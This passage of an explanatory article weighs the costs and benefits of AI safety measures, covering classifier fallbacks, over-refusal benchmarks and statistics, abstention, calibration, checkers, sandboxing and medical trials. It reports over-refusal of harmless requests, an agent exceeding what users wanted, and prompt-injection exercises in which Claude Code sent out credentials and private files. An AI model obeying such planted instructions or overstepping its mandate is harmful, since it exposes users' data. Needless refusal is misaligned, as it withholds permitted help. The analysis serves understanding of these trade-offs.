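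A filter's overhead can range from about 1% to about 25%, depending on its design. Users may never notice it. For instance, Anthropic charged the same price per unit of text for Claude Fable 5, which has extra filters, as for the version without them.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 provide the best-matched comparison of a filter's effect on accuracy. Anthropic released both in June 2026, and they have identical parameters, according to its *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers, which are triggered by cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers, and work to build frontier AI models.

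When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own programs to the model get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

Anthropic ran five capability tests on both versions. Since the model is the same, any difference between the first two columns comes from the safeguards or from chance.

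| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon (office and business tools) | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the first four tests, the safeguards lowered the score by half a point or less. On Terminal-Bench they lowered it by 3.7 points, and the filters diverted 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8. The accuracy formula predicts a loss of only 1.1 points (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9). If Fable 5 scored 88.0 on the attempts it handled, Opus 4.8 must have succeeded on only about 70% of the rest, well below its usual 82.7%.

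This may be because tasks that set off a cybersecurity filter are harder than the others. Opus 4.8 also had to finish work that another model had begun, which may be harder than starting afresh. Some of the gap could be chance, since 3.7 points is only about 16 attempts out of 445. Whatever the explanation, the simple formula can understate the loss on long tasks.

Toolathlon gives a rough indication of speed. Fable 5 took 19.8 turns per task on average and Mythos 5 took 19.0, a difference of 4%, though the number of turns is only loosely related to the time a task takes. Fable 5 solved 60 of the 108 tasks on all three attempts, and Mythos 5 solved 63. Both differences are too small to mean much.

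#### How the diverted share varies

The independent organisations that publish benchmark scores had no access to Mythos 5, but some scored Fable 5 in more than one way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI calculated one set of scores with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and another with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

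Anthropic reported a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 on those questions. The two organisations may have run the test differently, but the filters appear to have lowered Fable 5's GPQA score by about one point with a fallback and almost 40 points without one. A developer who forgot to switch on the fallback would have greatly underestimated Fable 5's ability in science.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions diverted is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about biology or hacking. About 8% of tasks were diverted in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

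On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so this isn't a matched comparison. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, but the article's figure is 22.0%.

In cybersecurity, the loss of capability was deliberate. Mythos 5 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser's code in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such work. But the filters also affected ordinary programming. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its finished version and documentation, without the original code. Anthropic didn't report a separate score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

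#### Biology and health questions

The filter was broadest in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that harmless requests were flagged and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

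Anthropic published no health scores for Fable 5, but the scores of the other two models give an idea of what a diverted health question could cost. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by physicians, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. A doctor whose every question went to the fallback would therefore have had a model about 9 points worse, even though the average user lost almost nothing. (Opus 4.8 also graded the answers, so the gap is approximate.)

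*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company believed that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that it is often hard to tell such a person from a researcher. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore had the classifier also block a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. The alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months to build a more precise classifier.

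This argument is convincing for most users. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got about the same answer as she would have the week before, while a programmer got a better model without the delay. The argument is less convincing for people whose sessions stopped halfway, who would have done better using Opus 4.8 from the start. It also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how much the model would help an attacker, which is much harder for outsiders to check than the number of blocked questions.

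In August 2026, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a fallback model. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

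The revision shows that the original classifier diverted harmless requests largely because its boundary was imprecise, not because filtering makes this unavoidable. The new version may still miss more harmful requests than the old one did. Anthropic checked that it still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but the post gives no rate of missed requests for either version. A filter can divert fewer people by becoming more accurate or more permissive, and telling which requires the rates of both missed and wrongly diverted requests.

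Anthropic later narrowed the cybersecurity filter as well. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than better detection, since users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write attacks that exploit them. On a test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the next version scored 74.6% with safeguards and its Mythos counterpart scored 75.3%, so the loss was again under a percentage point.

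#### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Under one of the original safeguards, Anthropic planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user. Understanding AI describes an outcry from researchers, who objected that they could no longer trust the model or measure it properly. Within about two days, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The company apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

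A hidden reduction in quality may harm the user more than a disclosed fallback to a weaker model, even if the answers are equally good. A user who doesn't know about the reduction may spend days looking for a mistake in her own work instead of checking the model's answer or switching to another system. Hidden reductions also make benchmark results hard to interpret, since a tester can't separate the model's ordinary errors from those the safeguard introduced.

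### Over-refusal and how researchers measure it

Even without a filter, a model can also refuse harmless requests, because safety training has taught it to react to words that often appear in harmful ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The first widely used test of whether models refuse harmless requests was XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023). It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its standard system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. It refused 14% without the system prompt, so much of the over-refusal came from a few lines of text that anyone could delete.

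A test with 250 hand-written prompts can easily become too easy for newer models, and developers can train models on it. To avoid these problems, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated the prompts for OR-Bench automatically. They had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, then used other models to discard any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a harder set of about 1,000 that even strong models tended to refuse. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts usually rejected more of the harmless ones too. Some later indices combine the two rates in a single score.

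Rates from these tests are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a refusal, because the test prompts are meant to sound dangerous and most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A rate measured on real traffic, like the 0.05% for Anthropic's newer classifiers, is a better guide, but the rate can be much higher among nurses or security engineers.

Anthropic's own test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5 refused 0.49%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 96.94% to 98.51%. The increase in over-refusal looks modest next to that gain in safety. The comparison is nearly matched, though the prompt also contains other guidance.

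The model had an over-refusal rate of 0.01% even though it was unable to answer "What is protein?" This is probably because Anthropic counts a request as refused only if the system declines to engage with it. If Opus 4.8 answers a diverted question, that doesn't count as a refusal. A company that replaces refusals with fallbacks can therefore report almost no over-refusal while many people get a weaker model than the one they chose. Measuring the full effect on users requires the refusal rate, the share of questions diverted, and the difference in quality between the two models.

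### Limited help in place of a refusal

To reduce the helpfulness lost to refusals, OpenAI has tried changing what the model learns. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the older method, a model learned to classify the request and then either help fully or refuse. This works badly when the same words could come from a professional or an attacker, as with the question about a lethal dose of painkiller. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the exact energy and electrical set-up needed to ignite a firework, which could be for a licensed display or a bomb.

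Safe-completion training grades the answer instead of the request. Each answer is scored for helpfulness and for compliance with the safety policy, and the reward is essentially the product of the two scores. For example, full ignition instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general safety rules, leaves out the dangerous values and directs the user to the manufacturer's manual might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the third kind of answer because it earns the highest reward.

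Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse in the old way. That comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in much besides their safety training, but the researchers also ran controlled experiments in which the training method was the main difference. In both comparisons, models with safe-completion training were more helpful and safer, particularly on requests with both good and bad uses, and their remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

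The controlled experiments are good evidence that one safety method can reduce a model's usefulness less than another. They don't show that safety training makes a model more capable, because the baseline was a model trained to refuse rather than one without safety training. Even with a limited answer, the licensed firework technician still didn't get the number they needed.

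## Measures that can improve results: abstention, checking and containment

The best argument that safety measures improve results is based on those aimed at the system's own mistakes. A system can abstain, or decline to answer when it is unsure, and a second model can check its work. A developer can also limit the damage a mistake could do. Refusals and filters guard against misuse instead, so they rarely make an answer more accurate.

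### Trading answers for accuracy

The simplest form of abstention uses a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that its answer is right, gives the answer if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise responds with "I don't know."

Suppose a model receives 1,000 medical questions. It is 95% confident of its answer to 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 30% on the last 100. If these estimates are accurate, it is right on 380, 240, 120 and 30 questions respectively.

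| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80 |
| 50% | 900 | 740 | 160 | 82.2% | 74.0% | 260 |
| 75% | 700 | 620 | 80 | 88.6% | 62.0% | 380 |
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95.0% | 38.0% | 320 |

The model is the same in the first row and the last, but in the last it leaves 600 questions for someone else to answer. A vendor could still describe the change as a 23% gain in accuracy, since 95.0 is 23% more than 77.0. As the threshold rises, more right answers are also lost for each error avoided. The 50% threshold prevents 70 errors and loses 30 right answers, whereas moving from 75% to 90% prevents 60 errors and loses 240.

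The best threshold depends on how bad an error is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this in the test itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

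p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points when t is 0.9. The last column of the table deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, and the 75% threshold scores highest there, as expected.

Abstention burdens whoever has to deal with the unanswered questions. If a hospital's doctors would have looked at all 1,000 cases anyway, they lose little when the system returns 600 unanswered. A person with a sore back loses more if the system doesn't answer and the pharmacy has closed.

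### Why most tests reward guessing

A model that always answers will make some errors however well a developer trains it, because some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives wrong. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post announcing the paper, OpenAI points out that a model can still avoid these errors by abstaining.

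Most tests discourage AI models from abstaining. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, guessing is always a better strategy than saying "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On the tenth, WildBench, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

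OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their ranking. Deducting a full point would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 and o4-mini −51, both lower than the zero a system would score by never answering.

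The careful model gave up few correct answers by abstaining. It would have matched o4-mini's number of correct answers by guessing right on 4% of the questions it declined. However, the two models differ in more than their readiness to abstain, so abstention can't be assumed to explain the whole 49-point gap in errors. Researchers could test this better by using the instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose to give one model the same questions at several stated thresholds.

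SimpleQA counts wrong answers and unattempted questions separately. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, two models trained to reason at length, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unattempted than two models without that training. OpenAI suggests that they may use their reasoning to recognise what they don't know. If so, a more capable model could also be better at abstaining. But a model doesn't always need much capability to recognise its limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to work out how confident to be in its answers.

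Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for invented facts won't be enough, because developers will keep training models to do well on the main benchmarks. This argument about incentives is plausible, but testing it directly would require training two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and comparing how often they guess.

### Calibration

A confidence threshold is useful only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, just as it rains on about 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.02 means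 an average gap of 2 percentage points.

Suppose the medical model above became overconfident and gave every answer a confidence of 90% or more. All 1,000 answers, including the 230 wrong ones, would then pass the strictest threshold in the table.

Ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven open models straight from pretraining with the versions that Google and Alibaba released to the public. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy changed by at most three points, but calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, but both versions of one model, Gemma-3-12B, got about a third of the questions right.

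Hu and colleagues call this part of the alignment tax, but they use "alignment" to mean everything a company does to a model after pretraining, so the damage may have little to do with teaching a model to refuse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a likelier cause. The people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound sure.

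Hu and colleagues tried to remedy this by merging, which means averaging the model's parameters from before and after this training. Lin and colleagues had earlier used merging to limit forgetting. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher scores are safer.

| Share of the released version in the mix | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | Safety score |
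|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretraining only) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 100% (released version) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half mix is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the models it combines, and its calibration error is half that of the released version. But that error is still about ten times the original model's, and the mix loses much of its ability to follow instructions and all of its gain on the safety test. Even the 90% mix loses about two-thirds of that gain and recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score drops similarly, from 82.8 to 58.1 for the 90% mix. That is below the original model's 60.3, which contradicts the paper's statement that no merged model is less safe than the one it started from.

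Merging therefore only partly restores calibration, and it does so by undoing some of the safety training. The results were best on Llama-3.1-8B, where the 90% mix cut calibration error on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy, but Hu and colleagues ran their safety tests only on the Gemma and Qwen models.

An older method, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's confidence by a constant without changing its parameters. The developer sets the constant using questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues object that the method needs such questions for every task and can't make the model more accurate. These objections matter less for abstention, because a hospital should test any threshold on its own past cases anyway. Adjusting the confidence scores also leaves the safety training intact.

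### Checking answers before anyone relies on them

In a second check, the same model or another one rereads the answer with instructions to look for mistakes. This can work because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation takes less skill than solving the equation.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a checker flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, which is 120 wrong answers and 40 right ones. If the system abstains by withholding every flagged answer, 760 of the remaining 840 answers are right, or 90.5%.

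If the system instead makes a second attempt at each flagged question, it might correct 60 of the 120 wrong answers and spoil 10 of the 40 right ones. That would bring the total to 850 right answers out of 1,000, a gain of five percentage points with every question answered. If an answer takes 10 seconds and a check takes 4, everyone waits at least 14 seconds, and the 160 people whose answers were flagged wait another 10. The average wait rises 56%, from 10 seconds to 15.6, for a 6% relative gain in accuracy.

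This gain might not come from the safety purpose of the check. The developer could have used the same computing power to let the model reason for longer, or to have it answer several times and take the most common answer. Few people would call either a safety measure. A fair comparison would give systems with and without the check equal computing power. The same caution applies when several models check one another's clinical advice.

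But extra computing doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues note that answering k times takes k times as much computing, and that an overconfident model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. A model that checks its own work may miss its errors for much the same reason. The strongest checks add information the first attempt didn't have, for instance by running the program the model wrote or looking up the dose it recommends.

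Some safety checks apply to an AI system's actions instead of its answers. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a separate model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. As in Anthropic's newer filters, a slower check examines only what a fast one has flagged. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use by its staff, compared with 0.4% when the slower check was added.

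The second, slower check made the system less safe, though. On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that the system missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The slower check can clear an action but can't catch one that the fast check missed, so users get fewer needless interruptions but more dangerous actions go through. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

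Routine edits inside the user's project skip both checks, and most other actions need only the fast one, which should keep the delay small. Anthropic doesn't give the delay in seconds.

### Containment and permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. This is also a check, and it may be the slowest kind, because the agent stops until the user responds. It also works poorly if people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

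The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a plainly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session fits the idea that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

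Containment lets an agent ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, or closed environment, in which Claude Code can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. The agent needs permission only to go beyond them. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out private files, and one that could change any file could disable the sandbox.

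Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't report the number of users or tasks, or how long tasks took with and without the sandbox. A large cut in prompts may save little time. Suppose an hour-long job normally brings up 50 prompts and the user spends six seconds on each, for a total of five minutes. Cutting the prompts by 84% leaves eight and saves about four minutes, or 7% of the job's time. The saving is larger if one of the removed prompts would have kept the agent waiting for an hour while the user was away.

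The 84% figure also compares two safety measures, sandboxing and approval prompts. An unrestricted agent raises no prompts, so a sandbox can't make it faster. Containment saves time only for people who would otherwise approve each action. That still matters because many organisations would never give an unrestricted agent access to their systems, and their realistic alternatives to a sandbox are to have a person approve actions or to use no agent.

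The closest thing to a measurement of finished work is Anthropic's report that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review). This is weak evidence that safety makes work faster, because Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison. Keen programmers may be more likely both to turn on auto mode and to submit a lot of code, and a count of pull requests leaves out their size and quality. Here, too, the gain would come mostly from removing prompts, which turning off every safeguard would also do.

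The case for containment is stronger on safety. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included an order to read a file of login credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the order came from the user, a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have detected the theft. A sandbox that blocked either the file or the outside address would have stopped it.

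A sandbox can't stop everything. In another case from the same article, an attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file that the agent would read. The agent sent private files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the sandbox let them through because Anthropic's address was on the approved list.

Containment can also limit what an agent can do. The Claude Code sandbox blocks the internet by default, so a job that needs to download something stops until the user allows it. Someone has to configure each new ability, and work that needs access to the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. In Anthropic's ordinary chat app, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on the company's servers. An error there can do very little harm, but the agent can't reach the files on the user's own computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

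The strictest isolation caused the most practical problems. Anthropic first ran Cowork, its agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the user could do nothing. Anthropic later moved the agent outside, leaving only the code it runs inside the virtual machine, so that Claude can still respond and help fix the problem when something breaks. The isolation also blocked the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers, so administrators can retrieve a record of the agent's actions afterwards but can't monitor them live.

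## Medical diagnosis: what trials and benchmarks show

Most medical studies of AI compare clinicians who have an AI system with clinicians who don't. Very few compare the same system with and without a safeguard.

### AI compared with no AI

The largest of these studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), tested a program called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the program sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave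 the plan unchanged.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits for the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the program, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

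These are relative figures. The program prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, which implies the error rate fell from roughly 34.5% of visits to 29%. Equivalently, the share of visits without a diagnostic error rose from 65.5% to 71%, a relative gain of 8%. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. That seems most likely for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%.

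AI Consult increased the median time a clinician spent on a visit by 26%, to 16.43 minutes, compared with 13.01 minutes without it. Clinicians spent about an extra hour for each diagnostic error avoided, although that hour also prevented errors of other kinds. Little of the delay came from the model, which answered in under three seconds on average once Penda had fixed some technical problems. Visits with few alerts took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of alerts rose, so clinicians were probably spending the extra time on the alerts.

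At first, many clinicians ignored the program. In the opening weeks they left 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as in the other group, whose alerts the program recorded but didn't display. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The unresolved share dropped to 20% but stayed at 40% in the other group, so the coaching accounts for some of the later gains.

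One patient died in each group, and in both cases AI Consult had raised red alerts that might have prevented the death. The clinician treating a young adult with chest pain had no access to the program. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, died during the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Two deaths are far too few to show an effect on mortality. When Penda telephoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were authors.

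In a smaller trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. This is the trial behind the Stanford HAI article mentioned at the start. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports median diagnostic scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, another review, reports a median time per case of 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, a difference that also wasn't statistically significant.

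GPT-4 working alone scored 92% on the same cases, higher than the physicians, yet having access to it barely helped them. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

The result was better for treatment decisions, where there is often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored between 6 and 7 points higher on average than those without it.

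None of these trials tested an AI system without its safety measures, so none shows that a safety measure improved the AI. AI Consult is itself a safety measure, but it guards against the clinician's mistakes, not the model's. The Penda study therefore supports the narrower claim that a checker can improve the work it checks if people have time to act on its warnings and do so.

### A diagnostic system built around a safety rule

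AMIE is Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which may question patients but must not give them individual advice. A physician has to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it.

The system uses several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them. A guardrail agent checks each message for individual advice before it is sent and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. When the conversation ends, another agent drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and plan. The physician reads these alongside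 the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. This review can happen hours later, so nobody has to supervise the conversation live.

In the test, actors playing patients presented the same 60 scripted cases by text to g-AMIE, to 20 primary care physicians early in their careers, and to a mixed group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both human groups had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

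| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Message to patient approved | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

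An automated grader produced the figures for diagnoses and next steps, but the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans. The human groups were at a disadvantage, since clinicians don't normally work by text or keep their opinions from the patient, and Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates them. g-AMIE also broke the rule against individual advice in 6 of the 60 consultations, even though an agent checked every message.

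The study had no group of patients who consulted AMIE without the guardrails. The high scores may therefore come entirely from AMIE's ability, and it might have diagnosed just as well, or better, if it had been allowed to discuss its ideas with the patient.

Raters judged the diagnoses both before and after the reviewing physician's edits, which gives something close to a matched comparison for this part of the safeguard. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. In the human groups the edits helped more often, improving the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and about 17% of the others. A reviewer probably helps most when she is better at the task than whoever made the diagnosis, and the trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that physicians often aren't better than the model. The reviewers also made changes that a rating of the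 diagnosis might miss, such as sending a patient to more urgent care or deleting an invented detail. On diagnosis alone, though, the human check seems to have made g-AMIE slightly less accurate, which is a small alignment tax.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Physician review therefore saves time compared with having a physician do everything. Compared with an AI system that answers patients directly, it adds all of the reviewing time, and the patient has to wait for the result. As with Claude Code's sandbox, whether the safeguard saves time depends on what people would otherwise use.

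### Accuracy and severe harm

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how bad its mistakes are. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured this by testing 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for their benefit and potential harm. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a necessary one.

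The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, accounted for 76.6% of all severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that only reassures the patient. It caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, a higher rate than any real model's. However, it made 29 severe errors while the worst models made about 40, so the paper's claim that doing nothing was more harmful than every model is true only when harm is measured by the share of cases with a severe error.

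Omissions matter for the alignment tax because many safety measures make a model say less. A model that refuses to answer a medical question avoids recommending a dangerous drug, but the patient may then never have the test that would have found their cancer.

Wu and colleagues gave each model a safety score. Each case is worth 1 point, every error subtracts an amount that depends on its severity, and a single severe error reduces the case to zero. The models' average scores ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%. These scores correlated at 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and at 0.64 with rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Each of these moderate correlations leaves around 60% of the variation in safety scores unexplained. The safety scores did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, or with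 a model's age or size.

The paper also measured what it calls restraint, the tendency to recommend only clearly appropriate actions. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Models that recommended too freely did harm, and so did those that made only a few high-confidence recommendations.

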